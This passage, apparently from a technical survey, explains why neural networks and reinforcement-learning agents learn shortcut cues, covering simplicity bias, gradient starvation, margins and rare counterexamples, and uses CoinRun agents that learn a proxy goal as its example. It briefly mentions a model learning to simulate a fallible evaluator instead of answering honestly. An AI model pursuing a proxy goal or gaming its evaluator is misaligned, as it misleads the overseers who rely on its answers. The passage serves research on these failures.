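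*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) works out which features lead when a linear network learns from clustered data. Let cluster $k$ contain a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, with its centre at distance $m_k$ from zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$ around it. If the centres lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue for each direction is

$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k m_k^2$$

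Suppose 95% of the examples are in a cluster where the cue and the cause agree, and 5% are in a cluster where they conflict. With $m_k = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the majority direction seven times as fast as the minority direction.

More training doesn't necessarily remove the imbalance. After training, the size of the weight on each direction is $\pi_k m_k / \lambda_k$, which is 0.90 for the majority and 0.33 for the minority in this example. If the clusters are very tight, with $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, the weights are 0.999 and 0.98, and the imbalance almost disappears. The lasting preference therefore depends on variation within the clusters as well as on their size. This doesn't contradict the amplification experiments, where linear networks were nearly unbiased, because the cue here has more examples rather than a larger amplitude.

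*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* derives a rule for nonlinear networks that combines predictivity and availability. In a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the feature with the larger product $\alpha_i \mu_i$ has more influence. An 85% predictive shortcut ($\mu = 1.04$) should therefore overtake a 90% predictive core feature ($\mu = 1.28$) once its amplification $\alpha$ is more than $1.28/1.04$, or about 1.24, times as great. The rule predicts which feature the network will prefer, but not how strongly. Its derivation assumes that the examples in each class are tightly clustered, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

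### Measuring availability on images

In photographs, nobody can set the amplification of a feature directly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* instead measures availability from the network's kernel:

$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g \rVert^2\, \lVert K \rVert_F}$$

Here $g$ lists the label, $+1$ or $-1$, that a feature would assign to each training image, and $\lVert K \rVert_F$ is the overall size of the kernel matrix. The score is high when $g$ aligns with the leading eigenvectors of $K$.

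In one test, experimenters added a small patch to the corner of images of handwritten digits. The patch appeared on 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 and on 5% of those from 5 to 9. Its availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels, which agrees with the footprint results. In a similar dataset, the cue was the colour of the digits. After 1,000 training steps, the colour label's availability exceeded the true label's by 0.098, with a variation of 0.013 over five runs. The evidence from Waterbirds was weaker, with a difference of 0.015 and a variation of 0.045 under the same loss function.

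Availability also rose when the experimenters increased the correlation between the shortcut label and the true label, so by this measure availability and predictivity are not independent. This is probably because when the patch appears mostly on low digits, images with the patch also have similar digit shapes, so the kernel assigns them a higher similarity. Making a cue more reliable can therefore make it both more useful and easier to learn.

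Earlier training can reverse which cue is easier to learn. In a dataset where most cats were dark and most dogs were light, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animal. For that network, the true label was also more available than the shortcut label throughout training.

The preference for easy features remains even after a network has learned both an easy and a hard one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes new classifiers built on such networks. When both features were highly predictive of the new label, the classifiers relied strongly on the easy one.

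The architecture also matters. Paren found that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were less sensitive than fully connected networks to noisy labels but more sensitive to the length of a parity feature. The Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

### How much data it takes to give up a simple cue

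If simplicity means a short description, there is a way to calculate when a more predictive but more complex feature should win. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule $p$ on $N$ examples is

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot h(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $h(p)$ is the average number needed to correct its predictions on each example. The learner should choose the rule with the lowest total.

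Suppose the cue takes 50 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the true cause takes 520 bits and is always right. Correcting the cue's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the true cause gives the shorter total description after $470/0.47$, or about 1,000 examples. If the cue is right 99% of the time, this takes about 5,800 examples. If the cue is always right, it gives the shorter description no matter how many examples there are.

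Marty and colleagues tested this theory on images of handwritten digits that also carried a colour and, in some experiments, a watermark. To estimate the description length of each feature, they trained a network on data in which only that feature predicted the label, and added up its excess errors on new examples until it had learned the feature. In practice, then, a feature has a short description if the network needs few examples to learn it. They used these lengths to predict the dataset size at which a network trained on all the features together would switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

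More data did not always make networks rely on the digit. When the watermark was more predictive than the digit but harder to learn, they used the digit with a moderate amount of data and the watermark with more. The theory predicts sudden switches between features, but real networks changed gradually and used a mixture of both around the transition.

Parity features show a similar dependence on data. Paren combined an 8-bit feature that was 85% predictive with another whose length and predictivity varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both types of network always learned to use the best feature. In another experiment, five short features were each 60% predictive and one longer feature was perfectly predictive. With 8,000 examples, the networks fitted the training data almost completely but generally failed to use the perfect feature if it was 10 bits or longer.

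### Whether "simple" only names what the network learned

If researchers call a feature simple only after a network has learned it, its simplicity can't explain why the network learned it. Some of the evidence has this problem. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* at first inferred that backgrounds in Waterbirds were more available because the network relied on them more than their predictivity justified. The later changes to the backgrounds are better evidence, because the experimenters chose them in advance. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the researchers defined the shortcut labels for photographs by looking at the trained network's predictions, so the definition itself produced part of the agreement on those datasets. The labels for the patched and coloured digits don't have this problem, because they came from the cue alone.

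Researchers can answer the objection by measuring availability before training and checking whether it predicts the outcome. Hermann and Lampinen did this with pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. They passed the pictures through two convolutional networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier to identify each feature from the networks' upper layers. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two features predicted equally well. In the trained networks, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks.

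Two comparisons are a small test, since guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. But the pattern also held for features that weren't visual. Hermann and Lampinen gave a network a linear feature that was 80% predictive and a nonlinear one that was 90% predictive. The network relied more on the linear feature, which was also easier to decode before training.

Marty and colleagues provide a stricter test because they predict the dataset sizes at which the preference will change, as well as its direction. Their method requires training on each feature alone, but the measurements from that training don't depend on which feature the model uses when both are present.

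Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt contained a target feature and negative text when it didn't. A second, spurious feature accompanied the target in training. Before this training, they measured how many bits a classifier needed to detect each feature from the model. The ratio of bits for the spurious feature to bits for the target ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 across tasks. The easier the target was to detect relative to the spurious feature, the more reward the model later earned on prompts where the two were separated.

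The model also needed more counterexamples (training prompts with the spurious feature but not the target) when the target was harder. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model earned high reward on them. The main experiment covered only six tasks, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which training had failed.

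Measured availability can still fail to predict which cue a network will rely on. In another Waterbirds experiment, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* shrank the birds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. The background label had lower measured availability than the true label, but the network's final predictions were closer to the background label. The measurement was distorted because the network began by classifying every picture as a land bird. That answer was right 78% of the time, and it agreed more closely with the true label than with the background label.

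### A coin beside a tall wall

All the image experiments above used classifiers, so applying their measures to CoinRun is an inference. Since the coin and the end wall are equally predictive in ordinary training, differences in availability could determine which one the agent learns.

The wall has the advantage in pixel footprint. If the coin covers 4 by 4 pixels and the visible part of the wall covers 4 by 40, the wall is ten times as large. A ratio of only four was enough for ResNet-18 to rely more on a less predictive circle. The coin's colour may make it easier to learn, because a distinctive colour is easy to decode even from an untrained network. The wall may also require more processing if it has the same texture as the ground and the obstacles, because the agent would have to recognize its shape or position.

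A tendency to move right whatever the image shows may be simpler than relying on the coin or the wall because it needs no visual feature, much like always answering "land bird". An agent would still have to see gaps and monsters to survive, but it could learn to jump over them without recognizing the coin or the wall.

Under the compression formula, too, adding more ordinary levels would not change the outcome, because a cue that is always right never needs correcting. An experimenter could test the availability ranking by decoding the positions of the coin and the wall from the agent's network before training, then moving the coin away from the wall after training to see which one the agent follows.

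## Gradient starvation: how one learned cue halts the learning of another

Availability helps predict which of two cues a network learns first, but it doesn't explain why the network often fails to learn the other afterwards, even when it has the capacity to learn both and training continues. Gradient starvation is one proposed reason. Training changes a network in proportion to the remaining error, so once one cue accounts for the training examples, little signal is left for learning another.

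### From rare features to weak ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where they analyzed a classifier with two useful features. All examples of one class contain feature 1, a share $r$ of them also contain feature 2, and examples of the other class contain neither, so the presence of either feature identifies the class. The network trains with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class.

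Suppose training stops once the network gives every example of the first class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Its probability for an example that contains only feature 2 is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-rL}}, \qquad L = \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

If $r = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, $L$ is 9.2 and the bound is 72%. To reach 99% on feature 2 alone, $L$ must be at least 46, which means an error probability of about $10^{-20}$ on the examples that contain only feature 1. In principle the network keeps learning the rare feature, but far too slowly to matter. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that examples from different classes never activate the same hidden units.

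Tachet des Combes and colleagues also made photographs of dogs brighter and photographs of cats darker, then trained a standard network to tell them apart. It classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. They attribute this to how often each cue appears, because brightness distinguishes every training picture while whiskers are visible in only some. But brightness is also easy to extract, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

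Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, replaced frequency with a more general notion of strength. They study a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters, as in the kernel account of learning order. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix with one row for each training example, containing the derivative of the network's output with respect to every parameter, and let $Y$ be a diagonal matrix of the labels, $+1$ or $-1$. A singular value decomposition splits their product into three matrices:

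$$Y\Phi = U S V^\top$$

Feature $j$ is row $j$ of $V^\top$, a direction in parameter space. Its strength $s_j$ is the corresponding diagonal entry of $S$, and column $j$ of $U$ lists how much of the feature each example contains. The network's response to the feature is

$$z_j = \sum_i U_{ij}\, y_i \hat{y}_i$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the output for example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The response is large if the network is confidently right on the examples that contain the feature. With $z_j^*$ for the response at the end of training, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

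$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

That is, making feature $i$ stronger leaves the network responding less to feature $j$.

The theorem covers a two-class problem with two features, where the model is trained using cross-entropy loss and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Each example contains mostly one feature and a little of the other, which couples the two. The stronger feature then starves the weaker one. The derivation approximates the end of training and assumes that the coupling and weight decay are weak.

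The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect with two examples. The first contains 0.8 of feature 1 and −0.6 of feature 2, and the second contains 0.6 of feature 1 and 0.8 of feature 2. Feature 2 has a strength of 2, and the weight-decay coefficient is 1. Raising the strength of feature 1 from 2 to 6 raises the network's response to feature 1 from 1.46 to 3.62 and lowers its response to feature 2 from 0.21 to 0.16. The network becomes more confident on both examples, so less error remains for feature 2 to correct.

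The effect can be much larger. The same researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When a small shift let a straight line separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this.

### What spectral decoupling shows about the mechanism

If high confidence in one feature removes the signal for others, limiting confidence should preserve that signal. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with a method they call spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

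$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \hat{y}_i}\right) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i \hat{y}_i^2$$

The network can reduce its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Greater confidence also raises the outputs on other examples that contain that feature, which increases the penalty. In the linearized model, the remaining error on each example no longer depends on the strengths of the features.

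In the two-example illustration, with $\kappa = 1$, the response to feature 2 is 0.08 regardless of the strength of feature 1. This is lower than before because the penalty shrinks every output, but it is one seventh of the response to feature 1. Under weight decay, the ratio is about one twenty-third when feature 1 has a strength of 6.

The researchers then tested the spectral decoupling penalty on a network that had to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. Colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Ordinary cross-entropy training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

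The network trained with the spectral decoupling penalty still learned to use colour. When the test images contained colour but no digit, both this network and the ordinary one followed the colour and were right only 9.4% of the time. The ordinary network gave its answers with almost complete confidence, while the penalized network's confidence was low enough for the digit's shape to outweigh the colour when both were present. The experimenters tuned the penalty using the test conditions, so the result shows that limiting confidence can help, but not how well it would work on an unknown shortcut.

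### The same effect in a policy gradient

Reinforcement learning changes the learning signal in one important way. Consider an agent that chooses once between two actions and receives a reward of 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Let $\ell$ be the logit, which is the network's raw score for the right action minus its score for the wrong one. The probability of choosing correctly is then

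$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

The agent chooses correctly with probability $p$. The update then raises $\log p$, whose derivative with respect to $\ell$ is $1-p$. After a wrong choice the reward is 0, so there is no update. The expected policy gradient is therefore

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]}{d\ell} = p(1-p)$$

Subtracting a critic's estimate of $p$ doesn't change this. A correct choice then has an advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one $-p$, and their contributions add up to $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$.

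In cross-entropy training, the label is the right answer whether or not the network would have chosen it. Every example therefore raises $\log p$, and the gradient is $1-p$. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) attributes the extra factor of $p$ in reinforcement learning to the agent generating its training data with its current policy.

| Chance of the right action | Policy gradient, $p(1-p)$ | Cross-entropy gradient, $1-p$ |
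|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Both signals vanish when success is almost certain, but only the policy gradient also vanishes when success is rare. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a version of this for three outcomes: success, an error, and a fallback answer that earns partial reward. The policy gradient shrinks to zero as any one of these becomes certain, even the error.

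**A cue of strength 3 and a cause of strength 1.** Let the logit be

$$\ell = 3 w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights that start at zero. The number $c_1$ is $+1$ if the cue favours the right action and $-1$ if it favours the wrong one, and $c_2$ does the same for the cause. In training both are always $+1$. The gradient is $3p(1-p)$ for $w_1$ and $p(1-p)$ for $w_2$, so the cue's weight grows three times as fast. The cue also multiplies its weight by 3, so it contributes nine times as much to the logit.

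When the logit reaches 4, the cue contributes 3.6 and the cause 0.4, and the agent succeeds 98% of the time. Removing the cue lowers the logit to 0.4 and the success rate to 60%. Reversing the cue lowers the logit to $-3.6 + 0.4 = -3.2$ and the success rate to about 4%.

Both weights receive the same factor $p(1-p)$, so the vanishing gradient doesn't cause the nine-to-one split. Cross-entropy would produce the same split, which would persist however long training lasted. The vanishing gradient does determine how large the cause's contribution grows. Without the cue, that contribution would eventually reach 4. With the cue, it would reach 4 only when the total reached 40, which would take about $4 \times 10^{14}$ times as much training. The cue would by then contribute 36, so the agent would still fail whenever the two conflicted.

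A network may learn the cue first because it needs time to extract the cause before it can use it. If the cue alone has already brought the logit to 4, the gradient for learning the cause starts at 0.018, about 14 times smaller than the 0.25 it would be at $p = 0.5$. If the cue has brought the logit to 8, the gradient is about 750 times smaller.

The extra factor of $p$ matters most in a distinguishing level, where the cue points to the wrong action and the agent should learn from its mistake. With the cue reversed, the agent above chooses correctly 4% of the time. Cross-entropy would give a gradient of 0.96, but the policy gradient is 0.038, about 26 times smaller. The agent rarely receives the reward that would correct it because it rarely tries the right action, and this gets worse as it becomes more confident in the shortcut.

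Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem of rare success on ImageNet. They trained one image classifier with cross-entropy and another with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The cross-entropy classifier improved steadily, but the reward-trained one made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with very many guesses per image.

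The size of the effect depends on the algorithm. GRPO, a method for training language models, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, this changes the factor from $p(1-p)$ to its square root. The gradient at a logit of 4 is then about 4 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$, instead of 14 times smaller. The division affects both weights equally, so the nine-to-one split doesn't change.

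### When learning one situation undoes another

Starvation requires only that two features help predict the right output on the same examples. If learning in one situation also makes the agent worse in another, the factor $p(1-p)$ can stop progress in the second situation. Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference and analyse it in an agent that faces two situations, each with a different right action. The situations share part of the network, so making the first situation's right action more likely there also makes it more likely in the second, where it is wrong.

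With success rates $J_1$ and $J_2$, the second rate changes during training as

$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt} = q_2\,(2q_2 - q_1), \qquad q_k = J_k(1-J_k)$$

Here $q_k$ is the factor $p(1-p)$ for situation $k$. The term $2q_2$ comes from what the agent learns in the second situation, and $q_1$ comes from interference by the first. If $J_1$ is 50% and $J_2$ is 10%, $2q_2$ is 0.18 and $q_1$ is 0.25, so the agent gets worse in the second situation while it improves in the first. Under cross-entropy, the same agent would improve in both. Once the agent masters the first situation, the interference fades, but by then success in the second may be so rare that learning there is extremely slow. The overall learning curve is then flat for a long time.

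Ordinary and distinguishing levels could be related in this way, because a stronger tendency to run for the wall helps in one and hurts in the other. The analysis also suggests random actions as a remedy. If 10% of actions are random, the agent sometimes tries the right action even when its policy almost never would, so the learning signal no longer falls to zero. Schaul and colleagues add that many deep reinforcement learning agents show no such plateaus, even in complex environments.

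### Overshadowing and blocking in animal learning

Psychologists have found similar competition between cues in animals. In overshadowing, an animal encounters two cues together from the start and learns mostly about the more noticeable one. In blocking, the animal first learns to associate one cue, such as a light, with food. Experimenters then add a second cue, such as a tone, to the light, and the animal later fails to respond to the tone alone.

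The Rescorla–Wagner model explains both effects with one equation. Let $V_i$ be the strength of the association between cue $i$ and the food. On each trial, every cue that is present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = a_i\, b\,\Big(R - \sum_k V_k\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is how noticeable the cue is, $b$ is a learning rate and $R$ is the strength of association that the food can support. The sum runs over all the cues present, so they have a common error. If $R = 1$ and two cues have $a$ values of 0.45 and 0.05, training ends with strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, which is overshadowing. If the light already has a strength of 1, the error is zero when the tone appears, so the tone gains nothing.

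Gradient descent on squared error makes this update, with $a_i$ equal to the squared strength of the feature. Strengths of 3 and 1 therefore give the same nine-to-one split as in the policy-gradient example. Blocking is more complete under squared error because the error can reach zero, whereas a policy's probability of success only approaches 1.

The equation describes a failure to learn about the tone, which differs from the active inhibition that can develop between goals learned in sequence. But animal experiments don't settle whether the failure is in learning. According to the rival comparator hypothesis, the animal does learn about the tone, and the competition affects only its response at the test.

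The model also helps address an objection to applying gradient starvation to actor–critic agents. Critics usually train on squared error, whose gradient has no factor of $p(1-p)$. If a critic confidently predicts a return of 10 and the agent receives 0, the error is 10 and the correction is large. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that classifiers trained on squared error are more robust because they don't suffer from gradient starvation. In a linearized network, squared error lets each feature direction train independently, so strengthening one does not reduce the response to another.

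But the decomposition merges a cue and a cause that always appear together into a single feature. This happens in the example with strengths of 3 and 1, because every training example contains them in the same proportion. Squared error trains the merged feature as a whole and divides the weight between cue and cause according to their strengths, as in overshadowing. A critic can therefore correct a cue that sometimes misleads it, but when the wall is always beside the coin, the critic's training favors the coin no more than the actor's does. In agents such as those of Langosco and colleagues, where actor and critic use the same image-processing network, features that the critic learns from surprising returns may still help the actor.

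### A theorem about a simple cue and a nonlinear cause

The formal results above describe networks that are linear in their parameters or start from idealised conditions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network under ordinary training with small batches of new examples.

Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a correlated cue that matches the label in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

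The theorem concerns an extreme correlation, in which $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. Training lasts about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no cue. By the end, the network classifies almost every example correctly when the cue agrees with the label and almost every example incorrectly when it doesn't. Training has three phases:

- **Alignment.** In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the cue comes to have the same sign as the unit's weight on the output. The unit then contributes to following the cue.
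- **Rapid growth.** The weights on the cue grow exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow, and the cue doesn't yet suppress them. It wins because its growth has an additional term larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.
- **Suppression.** For most of training, the network is already confidently right on the majority of examples. Learning about the cue slows down, and learning about XOR almost stops.

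In the last phase, the signal for XOR shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the average size of the network's output when it follows the cue. At $\gamma = 5$, $e^{-\gamma}$ is about 0.7%. This is gradient starvation in a nonlinear network, but it begins only after the network has learned the cue better than XOR, which happens because the cue is simpler.

The theorem doesn't show that the network would never learn XOR, because it covers a limited amount of training. If $\varepsilon$ stays constant as $d$ grows, the examples where the cue is wrong eventually limit its growth. The cue's weight changes in proportion to

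$$(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}$$

This is zero at $\gamma = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, where the minority's errors balance the majority's remaining errors. Enough signal remains at that point to learn XOR.

For this case LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a calculation for one idealized unit, not a full proof. In the calculation, the XOR weight overtakes the cue's weight after a time

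$$\tau = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

where $w_0$ is the starting XOR weight. If $w_0 = 0.01$, this takes about 11 units of time when the cue is wrong in 20% of examples, 35 when it is wrong in 2%, and 220 when it is wrong in 0.2%. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, as in ordinary CoinRun levels, the time grows without limit.

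The simulations used 100 inputs. In a network with ten hidden units, a cue that was wrong in 10% of examples dominated, and the XOR weights stayed small. When the cue was wrong more often, some units learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept responding to the cue. In separate runs with 50 hidden units, the network correctly classified both the examples where the cue was right and those where it was wrong, provided the cue was wrong often enough.

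### The margin account

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, instead attribute shortcut learning to the solution that cross-entropy training approaches, rather than to how its signal fades. An example's margin is its label times the network's output, so a positive margin means a correct answer. If a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the direction of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

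Their experiment used a linear model with 300 inputs. One input was a cue of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, another was a cause of size 1 that always agreed with it, and the rest were noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. When they reversed the cue's correlation with the label, the model's accuracy fell below 40%. The model had used the cue to classify most examples and memorized the noise in the others.

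Relying on the cue and memorizing the examples where it is wrong can take smaller weights than relying on the cause. Suppose the cue is wrong in 10 examples and there are 1,000 noise inputs. Relying on the cause takes a weight of 1, so the sum of the squared weights is 1. Relying on the cue takes a weight of 0.1, whose square is 0.01, but leaves those 10 examples with margins of −1. The model can raise these margins to 1 by giving small weights to the noise patterns that identify the examples, which adds about 0.04 if the patterns don't overlap. The total is about 0.05, a twentieth of the sum for the cause.

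Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the cause if the cue is large enough, misleading examples are rare enough and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. But if such a model has to give every example the same margin, it can use only the cause.

They therefore tested four losses that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of test images or comments where it did worst, usually one where cue and label conflict.

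| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Spectral decoupling | Other three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 72.8% | 81.4% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 75.9–78.6% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 60.1% | 69.9% | 67.8–69.6% |

Each average comes from only two runs. Pezeshki and colleagues had reported that spectral decoupling gave a much larger improvement on CelebA, from 40.4% to 83.2%. Their baseline was far lower, and Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay alone could move the baseline by more than 20 percentage points.

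The disagreement is about why spectral decoupling works. Puli and colleagues point out that it removes the shortcut in their linear data even though those data violate an assumption behind the gradient starvation theorem. Equal margins explain this result, which current starvation theory leaves unexplained. The benchmark results don't settle which explanation is right, because all four losses also limit confidence and so preserve some learning signal. The two explanations also overlap in the linearized model of Pezeshki and colleagues, where spectral decoupling gives every training example the same margin.

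Neither explanation gives a reason to expect spectral decoupling to help on ordinary CoinRun levels. In the example with a cue of strength 3 and a cause of strength 1, the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are 0.3 and 0.1, so the cue again supplies nine tenths of the logit. Every pair of weights with the same total logit gives equal margins, so a preference for equal margins does not favour the cause. The penalty also scales both gradients by the same factor, so it would make the agent less confident without changing the shares of the logit that come from the cue and the cause.

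If a few levels separate the cue from the cause, the margin account predicts that the agent will memorize irrelevant details of those levels. The same may hold for policy gradients, because the chance of failure, like cross-entropy, falls exponentially as the logit grows. But a classifier receives its strongest signal from the examples it gets wrong, while a policy that confidently follows the cue receives almost no signal from the levels where it fails. The agent may therefore keep failing in those levels without memorizing them.

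## Sparse reward and rare counterexamples: how little a shortcut costs

Explanations of shortcuts often mention sparse reward, but the phrase can mean either that reward arrives rarely, perhaps only once at the end of an episode, or that counterexamples are rare, meaning few training levels penalize the agent for following the cue. Either can be true without the other. If a designer rewarded the CoinRun agent for every step toward the coin, reward would be dense, but no ordinary level would penalize running for the wall, because the coin is there. If the designer instead scattered the coins, most levels would penalize running for the wall, but reward would still arrive at most once per episode.

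### What a shortcut costs in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound how much return an agent can lose by following a shortcut when counterexamples are rare. They scale the return to lie between 0 and 1, and write $\alpha$ for the share of training levels that are distinguishing. Training seldom finds the best policy, so they assume it stops at one whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy goal optimally in every level.

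The proof is short. In a non-distinguishing level, by definition, the shortcut loses nothing. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1. Over all training levels, therefore,

$$\text{cost of the shortcut} = \alpha \times \text{average loss in a distinguishing level} \le \alpha$$

The mix of levels may change after training. If a share $\beta$ of the new levels is distinguishing and the shortcut loses more than $C$ in each, its average loss is more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 1\%$, $\beta = 100\%$ and $C = 0.8$, a policy that lost at most 0.01 on average in training loses more than 0.8 afterwards.

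A difference of 0.01 is hard to measure. If an agent succeeds in 95% of episodes, its average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 1000}$, or about 0.007. The standard error of the difference between two such agents is about 0.01, as large as the biggest loss the shortcut can cause. An experimenter would need about 3,800 episodes from each agent for a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

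A shortcut's expected loss is the share of distinguishing levels multiplied by the average return it loses in them. A shortcut that loses 0.1 in 10% of levels therefore has the same expected loss as one that loses the full return of 1 in 1% of levels. This also gives a partial converse to the theorem: a policy that loses at least $C$ in every distinguishing level falls outside the tolerance if $\alpha C > \varepsilon$. Frequent counterexamples therefore rule out a shortcut only if it also loses enough return in them.

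When $\alpha = 0$, the shortcut loses no reward, so no tolerance is needed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce an agent with the wrong goal. It applies the lemma to a model trained on feedback from a fallible evaluator. The model may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly, even if every evaluation in training was correct.

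### Whether rare failures add up

The theorem shows that a nearly optimal shortcut exists, but training may not settle on it, because a small remaining gain doesn't stop gradient descent. Each failure changes the parameters a little, and there may be many failures during training. In the grid-world experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each round of training used 256 new levels, so a run of 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels. With $\alpha = 1\%$, about 16,000 of them were distinguishing.

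How much these failures achieve depends on the learning signal. Take the agent from the gradient starvation example, whose cue supplies nine tenths of the logit, and let the cue favour the wrong action in 1% of levels. If the logit is $L$ in ordinary levels, it is $-0.8L$ in the reversed ones. Ordinary levels strengthen the cue and reversed levels weaken it. With the policy gradient, whose signal also fades when success is rare, the two effects balance when

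$$0.99\, e^{-L} \approx 0.01\, e^{-0.8L}, \qquad L \approx 5 \ln 99 \approx 23$$

At that point the agent fails one ordinary level in ten billion and chooses correctly in one reversed level in a hundred million. Training would end long before then. With cross-entropy, the balance would come at a logit of about 4.6, or 99% success in ordinary levels. Rare counterexamples therefore counteract the shortcut much sooner in a classifier than in an agent that learns only from its own choices. The calculation assumes a single decision, a fixed nine-to-one split and no random exploration. Real agents explore, so the effect is less extreme for them, but its direction should be the same.

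The clearest evidence on whether failures add up comes from longer training. In a maze where cheese usually lay on a dish, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels still went for the dish after 200 million steps, but gradually stopped with further training. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not correct the agents. Correction may still have been under way, because at a share of 0.01%, 1.5 billion steps contain about 1,200 distinguishing levels, fewer than the roughly 1,600 that agents at 0.1% had met by 200 million steps. Failures do add up, as the objection says, but an ordinary training run may end before they have much effect.

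Shah and colleagues describe another kind of late correction. Their agent earned reward by chopping trees in a world that never reset, where trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree, and reward stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and nothing it learned later could bring them back.

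An old preference doesn't necessarily fade on its own, either. Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach one object for 3 million steps, then a different object for 3 million more. The agents still preferred features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object lacked those features. But the second set of mazes contained only the new object, so the old preference never lost them any reward. The result therefore shows only what happens without counterexamples, and it comes from one training run per agent.

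### How many counterexamples agents needed

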